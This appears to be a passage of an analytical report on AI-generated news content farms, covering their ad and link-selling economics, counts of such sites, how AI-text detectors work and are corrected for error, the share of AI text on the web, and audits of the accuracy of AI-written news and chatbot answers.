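Social media supplies a smaller but growing share of readers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, accounted for 10% of visits to the French sites in October 2025 and 17% in April 2026, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). The two samples of sites differ slightly.

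Operators can also buy advertisements to attract readers. This is profitable if a click costs less than the reader brings in. If an operator pays 3 cents for a click and the reader sees 20 advertisements that earn 0.2 cents each, the site takes in 4 cents and makes a profit of 1 cent. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that attract people with AI-generated women and send them to pages full of advertisements from real brands. These networks drew more than two million visits a month in early 2026. DoubleVerify estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

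To make a profit, the operator needs each visitor to see as many advertisements as possible, which explains the format of AutoBait's articles. According to Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, they were slideshows of up to 56 slides, and each slide could hold eight banners that refreshed every few seconds. One article could therefore have 448 advertising spaces. The researchers found the operators' instructions to the model in the sites' code. The operators asked for the most shocking points in the first slides and "real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief)" in every paragraph, and they gave sample headlines such as "A sore that won't heal".

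Some operators use a single visit to reach the reader again without Google. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes a fraud that the security company HUMAN calls Pushpaganda. The operators placed AI-generated stories in Discover and tricked readers into switching on browser notifications, which they then used to send scareware (software or messages that frighten people with fake warnings).

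### The break-even point

Whether an article pays for itself depends on its cost and on the site's revenue per thousand pages, meaning what the site earns from advertising for each thousand pages that people view:

pages needed = cost per article ÷ revenue per thousand pages × 1,000

On a site that earns $2 per thousand page views, an article that costs one cent to produce breaks even after 5 views (0.01 ÷ 2 × 1,000).

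Actual rates vary widely. Recorded Future (2023), a cybersecurity company, cites a marketing site's estimate that AdSense pays between $0.0008 and $0.020 per view, or $0.80 to $20 per thousand pages if a view means one page. The estimate is second-hand and three years old, but the range is wide enough to be a fair test. The table applies it to the prices from the previous section and to AutoBait's slideshows, which Nagornov and colleagues calculated cost up to about $2.25 each.

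| Article | Cost | Views needed at $0.80 | At $2 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, text only | $0.0006 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna with a generated image | $0.03 | 39 | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, text only | $0.06 | 75 | 30 | 3 |
| AutoBait slideshow | $2.25 | 2,813 | 1,125 | 113 |
| Demand Media freelancer | $15 | 18,750 | 7,500 | 750 |

AutoBait's slideshows would need far fewer views than this, because a reader who clicks through one sees many more advertisements than on an ordinary page.

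404 Media's reporter spent $365.63 on Prototype.Press. At $2 per thousand page views, the site would need about 183,000 views to recover that, or fewer than ten per article if it published 53 articles a day for a year.

A thousand one-cent articles cost $10 and need 5,000 views in total to break even, so one story that does well on Discover can cover the cost even if nobody reads the other 999. It therefore makes sense to publish several versions of the same story.

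Sites have little reason to pay human editors, because editing would make most articles lose money. If an editor earning $18 an hour spends five minutes on each article, that adds $1.50 to its cost. At $2 per thousand page views, the article needs another 750 views to cover the editing, compared with five to cover a one-cent web search.

### What operators earn

Manach says some sites earned hundreds or thousands of dollars a day through Discover. Krug and Manach cite one of Next's articles on the operators, headlined (in translation) "our job is to con Google to make money".

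The French audience figures suggest that only a few sites can earn thousands of dollars a day. In October 2025, people in France viewed about 4.4 million pages a day on all the AI news sites in Krug and Manach's sample. At $2 per thousand pages, that is about $8,700 a day, or an average of about $47 for each of the 186 sites the panel visited. At the highest rate, the average would be $470. But 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while the few largest had several million and could plausibly have made thousands of dollars a day.

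Manach's most striking example is an English-language site that earned its two operators more than $2 million from Discover in three months. At $2 per thousand page views, this would take a billion views, or about 11 million a day, two and a half times the traffic of the whole French sample. At $20, it would take about 1.1 million a day. The English-speaking market is much larger, so the claim is possible, but only for a very popular site paid at a high rate.

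Manach thinks that people spent a long time on the site's deceptive articles because they were scrutinising them and writing complaints, and that Google's system counted this time as interest. This is an inference, since he cannot see inside that system.

Google can end such a business by removing its site from Discover, but the operator may lose little. Waugh reports that operators often move to new addresses when someone exposes them. At $2 per thousand page views, a new $10 domain name pays for itself after 5,000 views. Some French operators have said that their home market is "overcrowded" and have started sites in other languages.

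Established publishers can't move so easily, because their names took decades to build. In November 2026 Google removed nine large French sites from Discover, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an openly AI-written summary of Next's reporting. Three belonged to the magazine group Reworld Media, and four ran under the addresses of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. The publishers must now rework their content before they can ask Google to reconsider.

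### DoubleVerify's figures

Advertising data suggest that the business grew quickly in 2026. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports DoubleVerify's finding that monthly ad requests to "AI slop" pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many of these sites as a year before, but their total traffic had quadrupled, so the average site had at least a fifth less traffic.

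An ad request is only the first step of the auction, so 834 million requests do not mean 834 million readers or paid advertisements. Fewer than two million complete views of AutoBait's longest slideshows would produce that many. DoubleVerify's category also covers any site with low-quality AI-generated content, whether or not it looks like news. Part of the rise may come from better detection. Like NewsGuard, DoubleVerify sells protection against these sites, and its report on AutoBait ends by recommending its product, AI SlopStopper. The company benefits if the problem looks large, although measurement alone is unlikely to explain a rise this steep.

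### Selling links

A site that almost nobody reads can still make money by selling backlinks. The buyer pays the operator to publish an article that links to the buyer's page. Only Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages for the search engine, has to find the link. At a hypothetical price of $50, one link would pay for 5,000 articles at one cent each.

Operators who sell links surround them with rewritten news so that the site looks like an active publication. Google could easily recognise a page of nothing but paid links. Google's rules forbid selling links this way, and its systems probably ignore some of them, but buyers evidently believe that enough of them work.

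Buyers generally want links from many different sites, since a hundred links from one site look like a single recommendation. Operators who sell links therefore need more sites rather than more readers. Manach says fewer than 300 operators launched more than 75% of the AI news sites he has found. About 100 of them run link farms of more than 20 sites each, and some run more than 100 or even more than 10,000.

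A newer version of the business, called generative engine optimisation (GEO), sells influence over chatbots. Manach says two of the largest French news publishers now offer sponsored articles designed to get a brand mentioned in chatbots' answers.

Link selling may explain why so few of the sites reach Discover. Of the 8,900 on Next's list in late 2025, only 251 had been among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most. Some of the others must have tried and failed, but many probably didn't need readers because they earned their money from links.

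## How many sites there are and how much web text is machine-written

The French site Next listed 8,900 AI news sites in late 2025. By 12 November 2026 its list had nearly 20,000, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France.

The number of sites is a poor guide to how much machine-written text the web contains, because some sites publish far more than others. *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, by the French media critics' association Acrimed, describes one site that copied more than 6,000 articles on its busiest days, while the South Florida Standard published three a day. The number of sites is also a poor guide to what people read. In April 2026, nearly 40% of people in France visited at least one of the 250 most popular AI news sites, which made up less than 2% of the list.

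### Counting the sites

NewsGuard published the first count in May 2023, when its analysts had found 49 sites in seven languages. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* noted that some articles were so bad that they identified their author as an AI. This was likely given the search method, because the analysts had looked for typical chatbot phrases. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they then used text classification to confirm that AI had written most of each site. The search would have missed sites whose operators deleted such phrases.

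NewsGuard later counted 966 sites in 16 languages, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. Its total was 3,006 in March 2026, and Jordaan put it at 3,749 in July.

Next's count began in early 2024, when Google Alerts started showing Jean-Marc Manach unfamiliar news sites whose journalists did not exist. By May he had identified about 75, and he and some of his students found that at least a quarter of these consisted of plagiarised articles. The list had passed 4,000 sites, at least 100 of them in English, when Press Gazette published *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*.

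| Date | NewsGuard, all languages | Next, French |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 49 | |
| May 2024 | | about 75 |
| September 2024 | | more than 250 |
| December 2024 | | more than 500 |
| Early 2025 | | 1,000 |
| Late 2025 | | 8,900 |
| March 2026 | 3,006 | |
| July 2026 | 3,749 | more than 15,000 |
| November 2026 | | nearly 20,000 |

Acrimed gives Next's total as 18,000 in late November, which is probably an older figure.

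Both counts have risen steeply, but both also depend on how hard people looked. In March 2026 NewsGuard said its list had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. If the list had doubled or tripled, the average over that year was only about 125 to 170 new sites a month. Operators may have started launching sites faster, but NewsGuard had also just started using Pangram's detection software, which could find older sites that the analysts had missed. The July figure fits the second explanation better because it implies about 185 new sites a month since March, though the figure may have been a few weeks old when Jordaan used it.

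The curve is also harder to interpret because NewsGuard stopped requiring evidence that a site lacks human oversight. The 12 March announcement omits this criterion and the tracker page by Sadeghi and colleagues keeps it, but both give the total as 3,006, so an outsider can't tell how many of those sites would have met the older, stricter definition.

Next counts sites whose articles are largely AI-generated and published with little or no checking. It leaves out sites where journalists use AI to write faster, or only for headlines, summaries and translations. Disclosure seems to matter less to Next than to NewsGuard. Acrimed found a local site for Digne-les-Bains, a town of 18,000 people, whose legal notice admits that a program writes the articles and that nobody reviews them before publication. The site fits Next's description, but whether it meets NewsGuard's criteria depends on whether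 a legal notice that few readers open counts as clear disclosure.

Manach doesn't use AI detectors, because he thinks they make too many mistakes in both directions. He looks for several kinds of evidence instead:

- how many articles an author publishes, at what hours, and whether the author exists;
- which company the site's legal notice names, and how many other sites it owns;
- which other addresses have the same registered owner or the same advertising account;
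- whether the articles rely heavily on formatting and question-and-answer sections, as chatbots often do.

Wikipedia's volunteers have partly tested this method. Next gave them a list of just over 800 sites that Wikipedia cited, and they found no false positives in their checks. This is good evidence that Next rarely lists a site wrongly, although the 800 were not a random sample and Next co-wrote the account of the result. The test could not measure how many sites Next had missed.

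Manach's list must have missed many sites outside France. In July 2026 it had about 1,500 sites in English, more than 200 in German and 130 in Spanish, compared with 15,000 in French. The English-language web is much larger than the French one, so the most likely reason for this imbalance is that Manach, a French journalist, mostly looks at French sites.

Large networks also distort the curve. Some operators run more than 10,000 sites, so identifying one operator could add thousands of sites to the list at once, even if those sites launched a year earlier. In July, the sites traced to fewer than 300 operators numbered at least 11,250, an average of more than 37 each. Next has also received more than 5,000 reports of suspected new sites through its free browser extension, which warns readers when they open a site on the list.

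Both totals are therefore probably too low. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that NewsGuard said the real number is likely much higher because detection is imperfect.

### How AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. There are two main kinds.

Developers train a supervised classifier to tell human and AI writing apart, using texts whose origin they know. Many pair human texts with versions that a language model has generated or edited, so that the classifier learns differences in style rather than subject. Pangram's detectors are built this way.

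The other kind of detector needs no labelled examples and relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. Because a model writes by choosing likely words, its output tends to have low perplexity, while people choose unlikely words more often. Perplexity alone is misleading, though, because an article about an unusual subject contains improbable words whoever wrote it. To correct for this, a detector called Binoculars uses a second model to predict each next word in the same passage, and calculates how improbable those predictions are according to the first model. It then divides the text's perplexity by this baseline, and flags the text as machine-written if its words are hardly more surprising than the second model's predictions.

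Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it does not flag.

Rewording is the best-known way to defeat a detector. In the evidence collected in *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026), DetectGPT, a perplexity-based detector, caught 70.3% of AI texts before a program paraphrased them and 4.6% afterwards, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. Trained classifiers also do worse on paraphrased text, with accuracy as low as 26%. Companies now sell "humaniser" tools that reword text automatically, so a content farm could add one between the model and the website.

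Madler tried to detect machine-written text by its structure instead of its wording, meaning the points it makes, their order and the evidence for them. He took 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five models write their own posts from the same briefs. A classifier that saw only structural features scored 97.0 out of 100 on a measure that counts both machine-written posts it missed and human posts it wrongly flagged. It scored 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts. Content farms are a harder case, because a program that paraphrases a reporter's article may keep the reporter's structure, while Madler's models planned their posts themselves.

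Detectors also do worse on ordinary web pages than on test texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the threshold of a free Pangram model so that it would flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark as AI-written. On web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, the model flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, so the cause was probably the sites' templates rather than their articles.

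Detectors are also weaker in other languages. The same free model caught only 36% of the AI texts in a multilingual benchmark, and Binoculars caught 15%. Pangram's commercial detector caught 71% of them and flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. NewsGuard uses Pangram's software and its analysts check the results, so its list probably leaves out many content farms but wrongly includes few sites.

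An AI detector's flag on a single text still proves little. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. Flags are more useful across a large number of texts, because researchers can estimate how many are mistakes.

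### Correcting for a detector's errors

Suppose a researcher runs a detector on thousands of pages. Let p be the true share of AI pages and q the share that the detector flags. The flagged pages consist of AI pages that it caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for p gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

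If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 10% of pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.93, or 8.6%. If it flags 3%, the true share is 0.01 ÷ 0.93, or 1.1%.

The second case shows why small percentages need care. Out of 1,000 pages, about 11 are AI-written, and the detector catches 10 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 989 human-written pages, about 20, so two thirds of the flagged pages are human-written. If the detector flagged only 2% of all pages, the formula would put the AI-written share at zero, because mistakes alone would explain every flag.

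A detector that misses a lot of AI text underestimates how much there is. Suppose it catches 36% of AI texts, like the free Pangram model on the multilingual benchmark, and wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If it flags 5% of pages, the true share is 11.4%. If it actually caught 71% of AI texts, the true share would be only 5.7%. The correction therefore depends on accurate error rates, which vary with the language, the length of the text and the kind of site.

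### A quarter of the crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate so far of how much of the web contains AI text. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains in Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and that AI companies use as training data. The pages come from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The researchers kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removed menus and login pages.

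A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the most important sites, so they ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of other domains that link to a domain. They divided the ranking into six tiers, drew domains from each, and picked random pages from each chosen domain. In the top tier, they included all of the roughly 900 domains. They then weighted each tier's results by its actual share of pages.

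They ran the free Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on the English ones. Because the two detectors work differently, a page flagged by both is stronger evidence than one flagged by two similar detectors. They estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human pages by counting every flag in the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a mistake, and used collections of texts with known authors to measure how often the detectors miss AI text. They then used a statistical model that applies the same logic as the formula above, with separate error rates for different kinds of page, and includes the uncertainty in those rates in the results.

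In August 2026, about 24% of the pages contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share barely changed before February 2023, then grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| On the most linked-to domains | 11.6% |
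| On the least linked-to domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The most linked-to domains include WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, the European Union and the Financial Times. Among the least linked-to are a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for nearly 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. When the researchers gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types, the gap remained, with 11.1% in the top tier and 26.7% in the bottom.

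PageRank can also be used to make a rough estimate of how much AI text people come across. It measures the share of time that a person clicking links at random would spend on each domain. This person would spend about 30% of the time on the top tier, which has only 4% of the pages. If every page within a tier were equally likely to be visited, between 15% and 21% of the pages this person saw would contain AI text, compared with 24% of all pages. Real readers don't click at random, and they find many articles through Discover, so the actual figure could be quite different.

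The non-English figure is the weakest part of the study. More than half of the non-English pages are in languages that none of the test collections covered, including French and Spanish. The AI texts in the multilingual collection also came from models from about 2023. If the free Pangram model detects more than 36% of AI text in these languages, the true share is below 17%. The estimate therefore can't show whether France, with its thousands of known farms, has an unusual amount of AI text.

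Other errors probably make the overall figure too low. The method counts any AI text published before 2022 as human, so it overestimates how often the detectors are wrong. The two detectors also tend to miss the same AI pages, so a double miss is weaker evidence of human writing than the model assumes. On the other hand, the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and then edited with AI, which many readers would not call machine-written.

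### Why other estimates are higher or lower

Several other estimates are higher than the 24%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Madler cites an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that AI wrote about half of newly published English articles, and another by the search-tool company Ahrefs that about three quarters of newly crawled pages involve some AI. Visokay and colleagues counted all the pages in each snapshot, including those from before ChatGPT.

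The AI-written share of the web can differ greatly depending on whether one counts only new pages or all pages. For example, if a web of 100 human-written pages gains 20 pages in a year and AI writes half of them, AI has written 50% of the new pages but only about 8% of all pages (10 out of 120).

The difference may also explain why the two trends disagree. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles rose sharply, then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026, while Visokay and colleagues saw faster growth in that period. If AI's share of new articles climbed from almost nothing to half during 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off, more AI pages would have joined the web each year after 2025 than before. The total would grow faster even though the share among new articles had stopped rising. If Graphite's plateau lasts, growth should eventually slow. Graphite also looked only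 at articles in English, while much of the web consists of other text, such as shop and company pages.

The Pew Research Center used a method closer to that of Visokay and colleagues. It also drew random samples from Common Crawl, but only of pages in English, and reported the uncorrected share that one detector flagged. Its results should therefore be closer to the 32.8% for English-only pages than to the 24% for all pages, but they also include the detector's mistakes. Because Pew's samples mirror the web, they contain few pages from the most linked-to domains and provide little information about them.

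Newspapers have far less. Russell and colleagues found AI use in about 9% of the American newspaper articles they audited from summer 2025.

### AI text and content farms

Most pages with AI text probably don't belong to content farms. A dog-walking service that asks ChatGPT to describe its prices and a charity that uses AI to correct its grammar both publish AI text, but they don't present their pages as journalism. Newspapers that disclose their use of AI also add to the 24% without being farms.

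A rough calculation supports this. The 900 domains in the top tier are 0.001% of all the domains that Common Crawl ranks, so it ranks about 90 million. Next's 20,000 sites are about 0.02% of them. Farms publish much more than ordinary small sites, but even if each had a hundred times as many pages in the archive as the average site, they would account for only about 2% of all pages. Known farms could then account for less than a tenth of the pages with AI text. To account for most of the rest, unlisted farms would have to outnumber the listed ones about ten to one, with as many pages each.

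The AI total can also miss farm pages. If a farm copies a reporter's article word for word, as Lit Sports News did, a detector should rate the text as human. It may also do so if the farm runs its articles through a humaniser. NewsGuard and Manach can still identify such a site from its other articles, its invented authors or its owner's other addresses, but a study that judges each page only by its text cannot.

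## How accurate AI-written news is

An AI detector can estimate whether a program wrote an article, but not whether the article is true. To check its accuracy, someone has to compare it claim by claim with its source or with the facts. Researchers have done this for American newspapers and for chatbots.

### The kinds of error

Errors can appear the first time a model turns a source into new text, and each further rewrite can add more.

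A model can invent a fact by combining details that its source mentions separately. In 2025 the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Google's Gemini how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". Trump was in fact punishing the two countries for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking, as the White House page that Gemini cited makes clear. The example comes from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which public broadcasters tested chatbots.

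Some false quotations are reworded versions of real ones. The AI search engine Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, who leads the British trade union Unite, as saying that her members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she had said they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". A program that rewrites articles should change their wording but leave quotations as they are. The same answer contained two quotations, from the union and from Birmingham City Council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

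AI models can also attribute genuine quotations to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the source it cited correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a similar mistake by Claude, which attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. In both cases the model named the better-known politician, probably because that name appears more often in its training text.

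A model that ignores dates can present old news as current. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Copilot also told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, in an answer that gave the date of his death.

Lost qualifications are the hardest errors to notice. According to Forum AI, Grok answered that US assessments had found no effective Iranian navy, air force or advanced air defences still in operation, whereas public reports had described them as degraded. Grok's answer is on the right subject and sounds more definite than the reports, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. Such small changes can be unfair to people. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison.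 The police had begun reinvestigating while his appeal was under way, and the BBC journalist who checked the answer thought the mistake would lead to an editorial complaint.

### The audit of American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, measured how much AI text newspapers publish and how often it is wrong. From a list of 6,175 newspapers, they kept the 1,528 whose websites had a working RSS feed. They downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each about twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025. They then ran the resulting 186,507 articles through Pangram's commercial AI detector.

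Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others looked AI-generated. The commonly quoted 9% combines the two. A mixed label doesn't show what the AI did. The reporter may have asked it to write half the story or only to polish a few paragraphs.

False alarms can't explain the 9%. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release, or 0.1%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of the newspaper articles, but it flagged 17,059. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper, so a check with another detector is useful. The researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through a competitor, GPTZero, which gave the same label to 98% of the articles that Pangram labelled human but only 78% of those it labelled AI-generated. The true share may therefore be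 somewhat lower.

AI use varied widely between newspapers. Those with a print circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, and smaller ones in 9.3%. Among the smaller papers, the median was under 3%, so a minority of papers published most of the AI text. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with three other detectors. In its collection of opinion articles, the share that looked fully AI-generated rose about tenfold at local papers after ChatGPT's release and much less at major ones.

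The Argonaut, one of the newspapers in the audit, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles credited to reporters who don't exist. It probably meets NewsGuard's definition of a content farm. Most of the other papers have ordinary newsrooms where some people use AI.

Readers rarely learn about this. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a notice about AI in seven of them. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had no public policy.

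### How often the newspaper articles were wrong

The researchers then checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They compared the claims with outside sources, such as official figures and the transcript of a local board meeting. They counted the articles that contained at least one hallucinated claim, which for a human-written article means a false claim.

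Such claims appeared in 41 (41%) of the AI-generated articles and five (5%) of the human-written ones, which gives the ratio of 8.2. In the Suncoast News, most of the quotations from the board meeting were not in the transcript, although many resembled things people had said at the meeting. The Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the end date of a programme that expires in 2027. The Advocate-Messenger, in an article about its own history, claimed to print five days a week when it prints twice a week.

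The researchers didn't check any mixed articles, though the ratio is often applied to all flagged articles. The ratio also depends on only five human-written articles, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 20. AI-generated articles were therefore clearly worse, but it is uncertain by how much.

A high ratio also doesn't mean that most false claims came from AI. The table applies the two error rates to the whole collection.

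| Pangram's label | Articles | Share with a false claim | Estimated articles with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | about 9,800 | 41% | about 4,000 |
| Mixed | about 7,300 | not checked | unknown |
| Human-written | about 169,400 | 5% | about 8,500 |

Excluding the mixed articles, AI wrote about 5% of the articles but about a third of those with false claims. People wrote the rest of the faulty articles because they wrote far more articles overall. The true human error rate could be anywhere between 2% and 11%.

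### What else could explain the gap

The 41% and the 5% may differ for reasons other than AI. Newspapers that use a lot of AI tend to be small, and a small newsroom with few editors would probably make more mistakes even if people wrote everything. AI use was also more common in articles about health and science, where a reporter without specialist knowledge can easily get a figure wrong. The study does not report matching the two groups by newspaper or subject.

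Flagged and unflagged articles also differed in language. Pangram flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of the English ones. That means about one in six flagged articles was not in English, compared with about one in 27 unflagged ones. Some of the errors may therefore come from translation.

The reviewers could also have influenced the result. The paper does not say whether they knew which articles Pangram had flagged. If they did, they may have looked harder for mistakes in those.

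Other factors would make the real gap larger than the measured one. If Pangram mislabelled some articles, those articles were counted in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike. AI-generated articles may also contain fewer claims to check. Ansari and colleagues compared about 600 paragraphs and found that the AI-generated ones named fewer people, nationalities and groups, 5.3 on average against 6.6.

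Confounding would have to be very strong to produce an eightfold difference by itself, so AI probably caused a good part of it. A fairer test would compare articles by the same reporters. The researchers had collected suitable articles for this, 20,132 of them by ten reporters whose AI use rose from nothing before ChatGPT to 40% of their articles in 2025. But they studied how much AI the reporters used and how their style changed, and did not check the articles' facts.

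The audit showed that AI-generated articles often contain real reporting. Among flagged articles with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one that looked human-written. Reporters may be giving a model their notes and quotations and asking it to write the story. Pangram also found AI-generated quotations in 1,376 articles, 973 of which were otherwise human-written. In one of these, a Calexico Chronicle reporter quoted a statement about a school grant that the speaker had probably written with AI.

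The researchers have since extended the collection to 12 June 2026 and rescored all the articles with a newer version of Pangram. Their changelog, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025), does not mention a new check of the facts. The 41% figure is therefore still based on articles from summer 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Chatbots that answer questions about the news

Answering a question about the news is harder for a chatbot than rewriting an article is for a program, because the chatbot first has to find the right source. No editor checks its answers, either. Chatbot error rates are therefore a poor measure of the accuracy of newspapers or content farms, though many people now get news from chatbots.

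The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test by journalists of chatbot answers. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, whether they separated opinion from fact, whether they added any slant, and whether they gave enough context. They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers.

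The 45% includes problems other than false statements. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was with sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Still, many of the mistakes are clear, such as naming a dead pope as the current one. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. For the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

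In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) got much better results from newer models. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, and they gave all 2,100 to six models with web search. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, and three others got more than 90%. GPT-5 got 85%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%.

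These scores are close to a best case because the BBC's articles are easy to find online and the correct answer was always among the five options. When the researchers removed the options in a later test, the best models' scores fell by 11% to 13%. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, because the models often relied on English pages with different details. When the researchers added a subtle false detail to the questions, models that had scored between 88% and 96% scored only 19% to 70%. The weakest model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

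More than 70% of the mistakes came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a model had the right article, it almost always answered correctly. A content farm's program already has the article it is rewriting, so the results suggest that a current model can usually copy a name or a date correctly. But answering one question about an article is easier than rewriting all of it, and the test did not check whether models drop qualifications or change quotations.

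Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May on a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Forum AI checked whole answers instead of single facts and found at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. This figure was bound to be higher than the share of wrong multiple-choice answers, because an answer that makes more claims is more likely to contain an error. AI judges marked the answers and agreed with the company's human experts only 86% of the time, so the 30% could be off by a good deal. The ranking also conflicts with that of Suzgun and colleagues, in which GPT-5 came fifth of six. OpenAI had released newer models by the time of Forum AI's study, which may explain some of the difference.

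Other tests measure whether chatbots repeat false stories that are already circulating. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) found that leading models did so 35% of the time in August 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

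Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to answer. The Western figure is lower than the 35%, but the two tests used different claims, so the difference may not be an improvement.

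| Test | When | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | May–June 2025 | Answer with a significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Wrong multiple-choice answer | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Answer with at least one factual error | about 30% |
| NPR | July 2026 | False story not clearly debunked | about 25% |
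| Lin and Blachez | August 2026 | Pro-China claim not debunked | 24% (Western), 53% (Chinese) |

There is less evidence about summaries. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

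### Content farms

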